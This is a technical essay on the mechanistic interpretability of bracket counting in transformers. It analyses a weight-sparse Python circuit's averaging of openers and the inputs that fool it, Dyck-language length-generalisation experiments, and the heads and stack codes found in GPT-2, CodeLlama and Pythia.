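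A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. The correlation with channel 1249 is weaker evidence, since anything that declines steadily with length would correlate with the errors. A more direct test would be to reset channel 1249 on a long list to its value on a short one and check whether the model predicts `]]` again. Gao and colleagues don't report this test.

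Testing the unpruned model matters because pruning can turn selective attention into a uniform average. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives an example from a model that chooses between "he" and "she" after a name. In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. Pruning removed all of that head's queries and keys, so in the circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Pruning could also have produced the uniform average in the bracket circuit. The errors on long lists make this less likely, since they show that the full model also tracks nesting less accurately as the text grows.

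### A bracket in a comment

The other test puts an unmatched opener in a comment before a flat list. The prompt in the Gao and colleagues diagram is:

`# Don't get distracted: [`

`values =[5, 3, 11, 3, 12`

The model continues with `]]`, although only one bracket is open because Python ignores the comment. The paper doesn't give a probability for this answer. It also specifies the unpruned model only for the long lists, so the comment may have been tested only on the pruned circuit.

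This attack is delicate because the words around the stray bracket dilute the average and undo most of the increase from the extra opener. If `Don't` counts as two tokens and every other word, number, symbol and line break counts as one, the prompt has 20 tokens and 2 openers, a share of 0.10. Without the comment, the share would be 1/12, or 0.083. The model's small vocabulary probably splits "distracted" into several tokens, which would dilute the average further. If the miscount depends only on the average, a shorter comment should work better. Replacing the comment with `# [` would raise the share to 2/15, or 0.13.

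Two controls would make the result more informative. The same comment without its bracket should leave the answer at `]`, because the share of openers would fall to 1/19. A comment ending in `[x]` would test whether closers affect the average. The share of openers would be 2/22, nearly as high as in the original prompt, but if the average subtracts closers, the pair would cancel and leave 1/22.

The errors should also cancel each other. In a nested list with a single inner row of 20 items, the share of openers is 2/43, or 0.047, so with the invented threshold of 0.08 the circuit wrongly predicts `]`. Putting the comment `# [ [ [` in front adds five tokens, including the line break, and three of them are openers. The share rises to 5/48, or 0.10, and the circuit correctly predicts `]]`. If long lists simply made the model less accurate, there would be no reason to expect three meaningless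 brackets to help.

Ordinary code could cause the same error as the comment if closers don't count. The line `x = grid[i][j]` has 2 openers in 10 tokens, including the line break, provided the tokeniser doesn't merge any of its brackets. After ten such lines, adding the flat list `y = [1, 2` makes 21 openers in 106 tokens, a share of 0.20. The circuit would treat this list as nested, although every earlier bracket has closed. Either the full model makes this mistake too, or parts outside the circuit correct it. Gao and colleagues report no test of this kind.

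### One long row or many short ones

How badly the average fails depends on how the elements of a nested list are divided into rows, not only on how many there are. A row of m items contains one opener and takes 2m + 1 tokens, counting `],` as one token, so the share of openers approaches 1/(2m + 1) as rows are added. If a single row keeps growing instead, the number of openers stays at two and their share approaches zero.

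The following lists all have 60 elements, with a variable name and an equals sign in front:

| Arrangement | Openers | Tokens | Share of openers | Prediction at threshold 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 122 | 0.01 | `]` |
| 1 row of 60 | 2 | 123 | 0.02 | `]` |
| 2 rows of 30 | 3 | 124 | 0.02 | `]` |
| 6 rows of 10 | 7 | 128 | 0.05 | `]` |
| 12 rows of 5 | 13 | 134 | 0.10 | `]]` |
| 30 rows of 2 | 31 | 152 | 0.20 | `]]` |

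The right answer is `]]` for every list except the flat one. Dividing the elements into more rows makes the input slightly longer but raises the share of opening brackets, so the circuit should do better on the longest of these inputs than on the shorter nested ones. At this threshold, rows of up to five items would never cause an error, however many there were, but rows of seven would cause one from the fifth row onwards.

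These figures are predictions from the mechanism. Gao and colleagues varied the number of elements but don't report comparing different arrangements. Such a comparison would also show whether closers contribute. In a signed average, 30 rows of 2 would give 2/152 and a single row of 60 would give 2/123, so short rows would offer no protection.

### Lists nested three deep

A third level of nesting causes a different problem, even in short lists. The list `x = [[[1, 2` has 3 openers in 8 tokens, a share of 0.38. That is far above any threshold that works for two levels, so head 80 is fully active, as it is for a list nested two deep. If the tokeniser has a single token for `]]]`, the circuit cannot favour it over `]]`.

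If the model has to write `]]` and then `]`, the difficulty comes one step later. Compare these two inputs:

`x = [[1, 2]]`

`x = [[[1, 2]]`

The upper list is complete, and the lower one still needs a `]`. The share of openers is 0.25 in the upper list and 0.33 in the lower, so head 80 wrongly favours `]]` in both. In the complete list, the bigram table probably prevents the mistake by making a second `]]` unlikely. But the table uses only the current token, which is the same in both lists, so its output is the same for both even though the lower one needs another bracket.

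A second head that applied a higher threshold to the same average wouldn't reliably detect a depth of three. A list nested three deep with one row of five items, such as `x = [[[1, 2, 3, 4, 5`, has 3 openers in 14 tokens, a share of 0.21. A list nested two deep with ten rows of two items has 11 openers in 52 tokens, which is also 0.21.

These are predictions too. The task's only possible answers are `]` and `]]`, and the three activation levels Gao and colleagues describe go no deeper than a list inside a list. Anyone could test the predictions by running prompts like these through the weights OpenAI published.

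### Dense models fail on long lists too

A later version of the paper adds that the long-list attack also works on "similarly capable" dense models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to weight-sparse models. They don't name the dense models or give their error rates, and they don't claim that the comment attack also works on these models.

If the result holds, training without the sparsity constraint doesn't remove the weakness. But dense models may not take a uniform average of openers, because at least two other mechanisms would also fail on long lists.

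The signal from an opener can also weaken with length when a head attends to it selectively but with limited strength. Suppose a head gives the outer opener an attention score 5 points higher than every other token's. The opener gets 89% of the attention in a text of 20 tokens but only 50% in a text of 150, where it shares the attention with 149 other tokens.

The other possible explanation is a statistical shortcut. If most long, unbroken runs of numbers in the training data belong to flat lists, a model could learn to predict `]` after such a run without measuring depth. Putting unrelated code before a short nested list would help distinguish this shortcut from dilution, because it lengthens the text but not the run of numbers. Errors should increase if dilution is the cause and stay the same if the shortcut is. Researchers would have to examine the dense models' attention weights to distinguish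 uniform from selective attention.

The result also applies only to "similarly capable" models, meaning those about as good as this small sparse one. Larger models might avoid the error or make it only on much longer lists.

### Why training tolerated the errors

The 256-token context limits how far the average can fall during training, because one opener always contributes at least 1/256, or about 0.004. The lists in the training data probably limit the drop further. Gao and colleagues don't report list lengths, but most lists in simple Python programs are likely short, and long nested lists tend to be tables with short rows, which keep the share of openers high. Unmatched brackets in comments must be even rarer.

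Rare errors add little to the training loss. If a nested list with a row long enough to mislead the circuit ends once in every 100,000 tokens, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is about 1.6 nats. This adds only 0.000016 nats per token to the average. Removing layer 3's contribution to channel 1249 adds 0.004 nats per token, 250 times as much. The rate of one in 100,000 is a guess, but the true rate would have to be many times higher for these errors to matter. A weight-sparse model also has a fixed number of nonzero weights, so any weight that corrects a rare error is unavailable for something more common.

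### What would repair the circuit

A second average that measures length, such as a start token's share of 1/n, would remove the dependence on a fixed threshold. With O openers in n tokens, the circuit could then test whether

O/n − 1.5 × (1/n) > 0

which is true for two or more openers and false for one or none, at any length. The difference between one opener and two is still 1/n, however, so head 80 would have to react much more sharply. For its attention on the visible tokens to go from 1% to 99% across a gap of 1/256, the constant g would have to be about 2,400 instead of 100.

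This repair would create a new problem if closers still contributed nothing. The circuit would then count every opener so far, and any flat list that followed another list would look nested. It would also have to subtract closers, with `]]` counting twice. With both changes, the test would become

(openers − closers)/n − 1.5 × (1/n) > 0

which is a correct test for a depth of at least 2 in code without brackets in comments or strings. Replacing 1.5 with 2.5 in another head would detect a depth of at least 3. Small transformers can learn rules of this form, since one of the programs extracted from models trained on Dyck-1 with a depth limit compares the same difference with a multiple of the start token's share.

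A bracket in a comment would count towards the depth. To exclude it, an earlier layer would have to mark the tokens between `#` and the end of the line so that the bracket detector could ignore them. That layer would also have to detect when `#` is inside a string and doesn't start a comment.

Giving recent tokens more weight is a simpler but partial fix. Gao and colleagues observed key channels in their models that grow steadily through the context and direct attention to recent tokens, so the models can learn this kind of weighting. It would reduce the influence of a stray bracket far back in the file, and unrelated code before the list would dilute the average less. But if a list has one long row, the openers are also far back, so the weighting would reduce their influence too.

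## Do models trained on Dyck languages fail on longer and deeper strings?

Most models trained on Dyck languages fail on longer and deeper strings when they have to identify which tokens can legally come next at every position. Models that only have to choose the type of the next closing bracket do much better, though they also fail on some patterns. These failures are partly due to the dilution that makes the Python circuit miscount long lists, but experiments that vary length and depth separately point to other causes as well.

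### How far one token can move the output

Hahn (2020) proved that changing one earlier token shifts a transformer's output by at most C/n, where n is the input length and C is a constant that depends on the weights.

The proof bounds how much changing one token can affect each layer's output. If a head's scores always lie between −A and A, its weight on any one of n tokens is at most exp(A) / (n × exp(−A)), which equals exp(2A)/n. Changing one token therefore shifts the first-layer output at every other position by at most a constant multiple of 1/n. A second-layer head also gives the changed position a weight of at most exp(2A)/n, and its inputs from the other n − 1 positions have each shifted by at most a multiple of 1/n, so its output shifts by at most a constant multiple of 1/n too. An MLP can enlarge the shift, but only by a factor that doesn't grow with n.

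This limits any model that classifies whole strings as valid or invalid. Flipping one bracket in a valid Dyck-1 string changes the total from 0 to 2 or −2, so the string becomes invalid. The model has to give opposite answers to two inputs that its output can barely tell apart. Suppose that the output is the log-odds of "valid" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "invalid") and that C is 100, an invented value:

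| Brackets | Largest shift in log-odds | Best probability for the right answer on both strings | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 92% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 51% | 0.67 |

A model that always gives a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and on long strings even the best possible model has a loss barely below that. Its answers can still be right, because Hahn's bound limits how confident the model can be but not how accurate. The hand-built network for Dyck-1 separates valid from invalid strings at every length because its log-odds fall on the correct side of zero, even when they are as close to it as 0.05 or −0.05.

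Layer normalisation can restore a faded signal to full size if no constant is added to the variance, a case the proof doesn't cover. With the usual small constant, normalisation still delays the fading. The proof also assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't apply to weights that grow with the input length n. Such weights could make a head's score for one token exceed all the others by 2 ln n. That token would then get n² times the attention of each other token, which is 99.9% of the total at n = 1,000 and more on longer inputs. A trained network uses the same weights for every input, so it can't keep widening the gap in scores as n grows unless its architecture scales the scores with length.

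In Hahn's bound, the size of C matters as much as the 1/n. A head that averages uniformly gives every token a weight of exactly 1/n, so the signal fades from the start. A selective head can keep its signal over much longer strings because exp(2A) grows so quickly. If one token's score is 12 points above the rest, it gets 99% of the attention among 1,000 tokens and 62% among 100,000. The bound applies to both heads, but at practical lengths it constrains counting far more than retrieval.

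### Programs that work at every length

C-RASP, the language of counting programs, gives a more optimistic prediction because its short program for Dyck-1 is correct for strings of any length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 proof by Xinting Huang and colleagues that an idealised learner is guaranteed to generalise to longer strings for exactly the languages that C-RASP can define. This learner finds the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to some length, but real training has no such rule for choosing between solutions.

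The prediction is that models will generalise to longer strings of Dyck-1, with or without a depth limit, but not of Dyck-2 with unlimited depth. Altabaa and colleagues prove that Dyck-k with a depth limit also has a C-RASP program. C-RASP can't look up the opener at the top of the stack, but it can use more counters instead. For every bracket type and depth level, a program can count the openers that raised the depth to that level and the closers that lowered it from there. After `([{}` the depth is 2. At level 2 the program has counted one square opener and no square closer, so a square bracket is open there and the next closer must be `]`. Dyck-(20, 10) needs 200 such pairs of counts, and unlimited depth would need infinitely many.

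A model won't necessarily fail on a language just because no C-RASP program can express it. Sälzer and colleagues trained transformers on languages that compare a power of one symbol's count with another symbol's count, such as the strings in which the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. C-RASP can't express these comparisons, but the models learned them.

### The 2026 test

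Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP and six other theories with the behaviour of small transformers on 19 tasks, four of them Dyck languages. They measured length in bracket pairs, so a string of length 64 has 128 brackets. The model had to predict the full set of legal next tokens after the start token and after every bracket, and its answer counted as correct only if every set was right. The researchers chose this format because testing whether a model can tell valid strings from invalid ones requires invalid examples, and it is hard to write ones that models can't detect by a shortcut. A model that gets every set right can also judge whole strings, since a string is valid exactly when each of its tokens, including the end token, is legal where it appears.

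In one experiment, researchers trained and tested models on strings of the same length. For each length from 8 to 256 pairs, they trained a four-layer model on between 256 and 65,536 strings, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The models used rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. A length counted as solved if any run got at least 90% of new strings right.

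The other experiment trained each model on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and tested it on strings of up to 256 pairs. The researchers tried three model sizes and nine ways of handling position, which makes 27 configurations, and ran each of them with five seeds. The results for the four languages were:

| Language | C-RASP predicts | Theories with one-token attention predict | Tested at the training length | Trained on up to 32 pairs, tested on up to 256 |
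|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth up to 4 | easy | easy | solved at every length | not solved |
| Dyck-1, unlimited depth | easy | hard | solved up to 64 pairs | solved by one run |
| Dyck-2, depth up to 4 | easy | easy | solved at every length | not solved |
| Dyck-2, unlimited depth | hard | hard | solved up to 64 pairs | not solved |

C-RASP matched the results on longer strings for 13 of the 16 tasks that allowed a comparison, more than any other theory. Two of the three mismatches were the Dyck languages with a depth limit. The third was a retrieval task that has no C-RASP program, yet some transformers learned it and generalized to longer inputs.

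The one successful run used a medium-sized model with four layers, 128 channels, a start token and no position encodings. It got at least 90% of the strings right at every tested length up to 256 pairs. A plain average of openers and closers should work best with a start token and no position encodings, but Altabaa and colleagues don't report looking inside the model. Only one of the 135 runs succeeded, so training can find a solution that works at these lengths but rarely does.

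The failures at the training length need a different explanation, because those models had seen strings of the same length and similar depth. Theories that assume each head attends to only one token predicted trouble with unlimited depth because such heads can't count. But real heads can average over many tokens, and the run that reached 256 pairs solved a language that these theories classify as hard. Their prediction matches the failures above 64 pairs, but their explanation can't be right for Dyck-1.

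The scores suggest that the failed models learned to give the same sequence of answers for every string. On Dyck-1 with at least 128 pairs, they got 20% to 33% of strings right. Altabaa and colleagues point out that a fixed sequence that treats the depth as zero only at the start and end would get about 25%. About a quarter of long random strings never return to zero in between. Each model's training strings all had the same length, so it could learn where the end was without measuring depth. A random string of 256 pairs reaches depth zero only about three times on average, counting the end, so training offered few examples of the positions where a model needs a counter.

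### Why a depth limit can make long strings harder

Models handled long strings with a depth limit when they had trained on strings of that length, but failed when they had trained only on shorter ones. The only success on strings longer than those in training came in a language with no depth limit. The way the researchers sampled their strings probably explains this seemingly odd pattern.

When depth is unlimited, the maximum depth of a random string grows roughly with the square root of its length, from about 9 at 32 pairs to about 27 at 256. The depth is therefore well above zero for most of the string, so the signed average d/t is clearly positive even though t is large, and the model needs only its sign.

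With a limit of 4, the depth stays between 0 and 4 however long the string is. In a long random string, about one position in 12 has depth 0 and another one in 12 has depth 4. A string of 256 pairs therefore has about 85 positions where the set of legal tokens differs from the usual one. If a model made mistakes only at these positions, and made them independently, it would need 99.9% accuracy there to get 90% of strings right. For the three positions at depth 0 in a string without a limit, 97% would be enough. The model must also detect the upper limit, which requires some measure of length.

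More borderline positions give a model more to learn from when it trains on long strings, but they also give a model trained on short strings more chances to fail. This explanation fits both columns of results, although no one has tested it directly. Researchers could test it by scoring borderline positions separately from the rest.

Some models with a depth limit can handle longer strings. Huang and colleagues extracted rules from a network for Dyck-1 with a depth limit of 4, and these rules hold at any length. However, a trained network can follow them only as long as its attention stays even enough and its thresholds stay sharp enough.

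### How long must the training strings be?

If short training strings fit several rules, longer strings could rule out the wrong rules. Yang and colleagues ask how long the strings must be. They assume an ideal learner that sees every string up to length N with the correct label, knows an upper limit on the size of the correct program, and searches perfectly. N is large enough if, for any two different languages with programs within that limit, some string of length N or less belongs to one language but not the other.

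Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length N from the size of a C-RASP program with two or more layers. For any system of whole-number equations, such as x × y = z, they show how to write a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the system has a solution. The number of times each symbol appears in the string gives the value of one variable. If N were computable, an algorithm could decide whether any such system has a solution by checking all strings up to length N, but no algorithm can decide this, as has been known since 1970. The same result holds for transformers with two or more layers, because C-RASP programs translate into transformers of the same depth.

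For transformers that use a fixed number of bits everywhere, including inside attention, there is provably a bound on the training length required. Training strings of a length exponential in the size of the program are enough, and in the worst case at least one string of that length is necessary. But these transformers can recognise only languages that a machine with finite memory can recognise, so the bound doesn't cover Dyck-1 with unlimited depth.

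Neither theorem gives a training length for a particular Dyck language. The negative result covers all programs of a given size together, and some of them encode very hard equations. A Dyck language can still be easy to distinguish from the languages most similar to it. For instance, the ten-bracket string `((((()))))` is allowed under a depth limit of 5 but not under a limit of 4.

Other rivals stay hidden for longer. Consider a model that treats a closer as legal whenever

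d/t > 1/100

The rule d/n > 1/100, where d is the depth and n is the number of brackets read so far, gives the same answers as the correct rule, d > 0, on every valid string of up to 100 brackets. The first error comes at the 101st bracket if the depth there is 1, because 1/101 is less than 1/100. A model trained on strings of up to 32 pairs, or 64 brackets, would score perfectly in training with either rule. The wrong rule takes a slightly longer C-RASP program because it has to contain the number 100, so the idealised learner would select d > 0. Gradient descent can learn either rule, since a small positive threshold causes no errors in training.

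### Telling the causes apart

In this example, "a diluted signal" and "a wrong solution" are two descriptions of the same failure. The signal shrinks with length in every model that averages, but this shrinking causes errors only if the model has learned a threshold that doesn't shrink with it. Other failures can occur without dilution, and several of the experiments help distinguish them.

Position encodings are the easiest cause to isolate because researchers can remove them and leave everything else unchanged. A learned encoding for position 100 stays untrained if no training string is that long. Rotary encodings exist for every position, but longer strings produce query-key distances that the model has never encountered. In the 2026 test, models with different encodings received the same strings in the same order, and only a model without position encodings generalized to 256 pairs on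 Dyck-1 with no depth limit. This is good evidence that unfamiliar encodings hurt generalization to longer strings. But removing them was not enough, since 14 of the 15 runs with no encodings and a start token (five seeds for each of three model sizes) failed to reach that length.

Performance depends heavily on which solution training finds, and that can change with the seed alone. The four other runs of the successful configuration had the same architecture and training distribution, so neither the limits of the architecture nor unfamiliar positions can explain why they did worse. They must have learned something different, or a less exact version of the same rule.

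The effect of dilution is harder to isolate in these results. The successful run handled the weakest signals in the test, gaps of about 2/512 near the end of the string, so dilution alone doesn't prevent a small transformer from handling Dyck-1 strings with 256 pairs. To measure its effect in a model that fails, one could multiply the averaging head's output by t/64 at every position t after the 64th, which would restore the signal to its scale in training. If accuracy returned, the shrinking signal would be the cause. None of the experiments described here includes this test.

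To separate the effect of depth from that of length, researchers need deeper strings that are no longer than the training strings. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model on Dyck-(30, 5) strings of 10 to 40 brackets, then froze the weights and gave the models strings of the same lengths but with depths of up to 10. Probes refitted on the deeper strings read the type of each open bracket less reliably from ordinary sequence models than from the team's own recurrent model. Because the lengths didn't change, the loss can't come from length, so depth is a separate source of difficulty.

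This probe is a doubtful measure for a transformer, though. A transformer can look up the lower brackets when it needs them, so a probe's failure to find them at the current position may reflect a different method rather than an error. The transformer's predictions on the deeper strings would be a better test.

One reason to expect errors at depths not seen in training is that the codes for neighbouring depths become more similar as depth increases. Layer normalisation turns d/t and 1/t into a direction for each depth. The directions for depths 5 and 6 are 1.8 degrees apart, while those for depths 10 and 11 are only 0.5 degrees apart. If a matching head has learned to score depth 5 five points above depth 6, the same weights would score depth 10 only 0.4 points above depth 11. The right token would then get about 1.5 times as much attention as a wrong one, instead of 148 times. Training that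 never requires the model to separate depths 10 and 11 does not favour the larger weights needed to do so. The angle between directions depends only on depth, so longer strings would not cause this problem unless they were also deeper.

### Why choosing a closer is easier

The matching models of Sharma and colleagues got at least 99.4% of distant closers right on strings of 128 tokens or more. Part of the difference between this result and the failures in the 2026 test comes from the scoring. That test requires 513 predictions for a string of 256 pairs. A model with a 99.4% chance of getting each prediction right, independently of the others, would get the whole string right less than 5% of the time. To reach the 90% threshold, it would need 99.98% accuracy on each prediction.

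Choosing the type of closing bracket is also easier, because it doesn't require checking whether the depth is exactly zero or at its limit. The model copies the type from the opening bracket, and this signal doesn't weaken in longer strings as an average does, provided that the opening bracket still receives most of the attention.

The reported figures suggest that the second-layer head can keep attending mostly to the stack top even in long strings. The stack top received 98% to 99.7% of the head's attention, so if the other tokens' scores were all equal, its score must have been 8 to 10 points higher than theirs. With the same advantage, it would keep at least half the attention until the head could see between 3,700 and 25,000 tokens. Hahn's bound allows this because its constant is large. The estimate also assumes that the first layer still supplies usable depth information at those lengths,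 which would become increasingly difficult for an averaging head.

On strings deeper than the training language allows, sometimes only a model's choice of closing bracket can be judged right or wrong. Dyck-(20, 10) limits depth to 10, so a model trained on it is correct to reject an eleventh open bracket. But the rule that a closer must match the most recent unclosed bracket applies at any depth. A model can sometimes follow this rule even if its codes for unfamiliar depths are hard to tell apart. Directly after an opener, that opener is the one to match, so an attention head that prefers recent openers will be right. The head starts making errors after a closer, because the most recent opener has then already been closed.

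Takashiro and colleagues tested closers on a pattern that removes most of this help. The string starts with a few openers and then keeps repeating a short pair, as in `[()()()()`. After every `(` the answer is `)`, which the current token is enough to determine. After every `)` the answer is `]`, and its opener gets farther away with each repetition. Their transformer, trained on strings of up to 40 brackets, began to fail soon after that length. They also fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B-Base on the same short strings. At a length of 20,480 its accuracy was about 50%, which they describe as chance. A model would also score 50% if it got every answer after an opener right and every answer after a closer wrong.

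This pattern is the hardest case for a selective head, because all the `(` tokens compete with a single `[` and favour the same wrong answer. If the score of `[` is 5 points higher than that of each `(`, it outweighs them until there are 148 of them, at about 300 brackets. A 10-point advantage would last until about 44,000 brackets. In random strings the stack top is usually much closer, so good results on long random strings don't guarantee good results here. The pattern also differs from the training strings in more than length, so the unfamiliar arrangement could account for part of the failure.

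The training strings did contain enough information to learn the rule. Takashiro and colleagues' recurrent model, trained on the same strings, stayed about 80% accurate up to a length of 100,000. Half of the answers on this pattern are easy, so the model still got about two in five of the hard ones wrong.

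## Do ordinary pretrained models handle brackets the same way?

Researchers have found some of the same mechanisms in ordinary pretrained models as in the small ones, including heads that attend to unclosed brackets. They have not found a head that determines how many brackets to close by taking a uniform average over tokens. Many heads and neurons contribute to predicting the next closing bracket, and one model encodes much of the stack rather than a single number for depth.

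### Closing up to four parentheses at once

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama2-7b, its code-trained relative CodeLlama-7b, and Pythia-6.9b. The models had to finish a line of Python after a comment that describes it:

`#print the string 691`

`print(str(691`

The right answer is `))`. Lines with extra calls to `str` need three or four closing parentheses, and a line without `str` needs only one. All the tokenisers have a single token for each of these four answers, so the model must predict the number in one step, as it does with `]` and `]]`.

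Every model got at least 99% of the prompts right when the answer was one or two closers. Three and four were much harder. The table also shows how many heads favoured the right answer reliably:

| Model | Accuracy, three closers | Accuracy, four closers | Heads in the model | Reliable for one answer | Reliable for two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 |
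| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 |

The researchers measured reliability with the *logit lens*, which multiplies each head's output at the last position by the model's final matrix to get the head's own score for every token. They counted a head as correct on a prompt if it scored the right answer highest among the four, and as reliable for an answer if it was correct on at least 70% of the prompts with that answer.

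A head can be reliable for one answer without counting brackets. For example, a head that favours `))` on every prompt is always correct when two closers are missing and never correct otherwise. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) found such a head in CodeLlama, in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*. Many of the heads in the fifth column may therefore not count anything. By contrast, head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama was almost always correct for all four answers, while the full model averaged 96%.

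Neurons are more limited, because each one can favour at most two of the four answers. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. The vector ranks the answers in a fixed order, and a negative coefficient reverses that order. One CodeLlama neuron has an average coefficient of −1.04 when the answer is `)` and 1.29 when it is `))))`, but a positive coefficient also raises the score of `)))`, which is wrong in the second case. The sparse Python circuit also writes its result to a single channel, but it only has to choose between two answers.

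Rai and colleagues found this lack of selectivity in every head and neuron they examined. Some usually promoted the correct token when it was needed, but even these promoted that token when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that models fail when the many unreliable components outweigh the few reliable ones.

### Strengthening the reliable heads

If that is correct, amplifying the reliable heads should fix the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads first by how many of the four answers they handled reliably, then by how accurately they promoted the right tokens. They multiplied the top heads' outputs by a constant between 1.1 and 2.

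Ten heads were enough to raise GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on both three and four closers. With up to 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on all four answers, except that GPT-2 Small improved little on four closers. Each model used one set of heads and one multiplier throughout, so a general bias towards longer answers can't explain the gains.

The test was narrow, however, because its prompts used the same templates as the ranking prompts and differed only in the three-digit number. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the effect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, amplifying 20 heads let Llama2-7b solve nine more problems and Pythia-6.9b one more, while CodeLlama solved one fewer. The intervention did little harm to ordinary coding, but these scores don't measure how many bracket errors it fixed.

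The experiments also showed that different sets of heads can produce the same answer. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. The sparse Python model is also somewhat redundant, since layer 3 repeats the average from layer 2, but both layers write to the same channel and a single head applies the threshold.

### Does the count come from an average?

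The prompts can't settle this, because none of their brackets has closed yet. Depth equals the number of openers, and each extra opener lengthens the line by the same two tokens. If every word, digit, symbol and line break counts as one token, the shares of openers are:

| Answer | Openers | Tokens | Share of openers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `)` | 1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| `))` | 2 | 15 | 0.13 |
| `)))` | 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
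| `))))` | 4 | 19 | 0.21 |

A uniform average would put the four cases in the right order, and the shrinking gaps between them would fit the poor results on three and four closers. But a model could also count the calls to `str` or measure the length of the line. The longer answers are probably also rarer in training data, which could explain the errors without any dilution.

Miller and colleagues did include brackets that had already closed. Their 168 prompts for CodeLlama contained 2 to 12 openers, and the model got 88% right. All 20 errors came from lines that had nine to eleven openers and needed three more closers. Such lines would be harder under dilution, but also under most other ways of counting.

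The two papers describe the attention of CodeLlama's best head differently. According to Rai and colleagues, it attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. In their prompts that name is `print`, and under causal masking the vectors at `print` can't depend on the calls that follow it, so they contain the same information about nesting whether the answer is one closing bracket or four. If this description is right, the number of closing brackets needed must affect the head's output through the amount of attention `print` receives, or through the smaller contributions of other tokens.

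Miller and colleagues describe the same head as attending to the innermost unclosed call, which would be easier to explain. That call comes after all the other openers, so earlier layers could compute the depth at its position, and the head could then copy the result.

Neither paper traces how those earlier layers would do this. Rai and colleagues examined what heads and neurons contribute directly to the output at the last position. An averaging head in an early layer would usually affect the output through later layers, so their counts of reliable heads could easily miss it. They also used activation patching to find heads that do intermediate work, but only to compare two ways of choosing which heads to amplify.

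### A code for the stack in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) traced a longer chain of steps in Pythia-1B. They needed a known circuit to test whether the parts of a network that matter for a task are also the parts whose weights the task constrains most tightly. They gave the model the prefix `Brackets:` followed by Dyck strings with two or four bracket types, and scored it wherever the next token was a closing bracket.

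Pythia-1B is a base model, trained to continue general text, and it is not very good at this task. With four bracket types, its top prediction was:

| Top prediction | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| The correct closer | 59.5% |
| An opener | 31.0% |
| A closer of the wrong type | 6.0% |
| Another token | 3.5% |

Openers make up 77% of the errors, and at 89% of these positions an opener was a legal continuation. Among the four closers alone, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time. Copying the type of the latest opener would score about two thirds, because with the researchers' settings roughly 55% of closers directly follow their opener and a quarter of the rest would match by chance. The small Dyck models of Sharma and colleagues got at least 98% of even the distant closers right.

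To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues ablated each of the model's 128 heads and 16 MLPs, and then restored parts to an ablated model until it recovered most of its preference for the right closer. With the help of attention patterns and probes, they assigned 26 of the 144 components to five stages:

| Stage | Components (layers count from 0) |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | All eight heads and the MLP in layer 0 |
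| Update the stack | The MLPs in layers 1 to 5, one head in layer 1 and two in layer 2 |
| Read the required type | Three heads in layer 7, one in layer 9 and one in layer 14 |
| Turn the type into a closer | The MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

The second stage writes the code for the stack. Ji and colleagues call each place in the stack a *slot* and approximate the stack's contribution to the residual stream as a sum of two vectors per open bracket. One vector marks the slot as filled, and the other gives the type of the bracket in it. The codes for two short strings are:

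`([` → filled₁ + round₁ + filled₂ + square₂

`[(` → filled₁ + square₁ + filled₂ + round₂

The average of the openers is the same for both strings, but the stack code differs, so the code also contains the order needed for matching. The four type vectors for a slot sum to zero, so they span three dimensions. The vector for "filled" adds a fourth dimension to each slot, so six slots take 24.

Removing these 24 dimensions from the outputs of the second stage cut closer accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8% on new artificial strings. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Removing the code also lowered accuracy on 177 closers in natural text, from 83.6% to 58.2%.

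The random subspaces are a weak control, as they were for Singh's counting models, since 24 random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space contain only about 1% of a vector's squared length on average. Directions with equally strong activations but no relation to the stack would make a fairer comparison. The intervention also removes the "filled" vectors and the type vectors together, so it doesn't show whether the model uses depth separately from type. Removing only the six "filled" directions would test that, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

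### Storing the stack and looking it up

In the small Dyck models, patching showed that the current position didn't contain the type of the matching opener until the second-layer head copied it there. Pythia-1B seems to store part of the stack at the current position much earlier. Probes on the layer 5 vectors identified the types of the four oldest open brackets with accuracies of 79%, 61%, 57% and 50%, compared with 25% for guessing among four types. This copy of the stack is imprecise, but a head that only looks up the matching opener at the end wouldn't need any copy.

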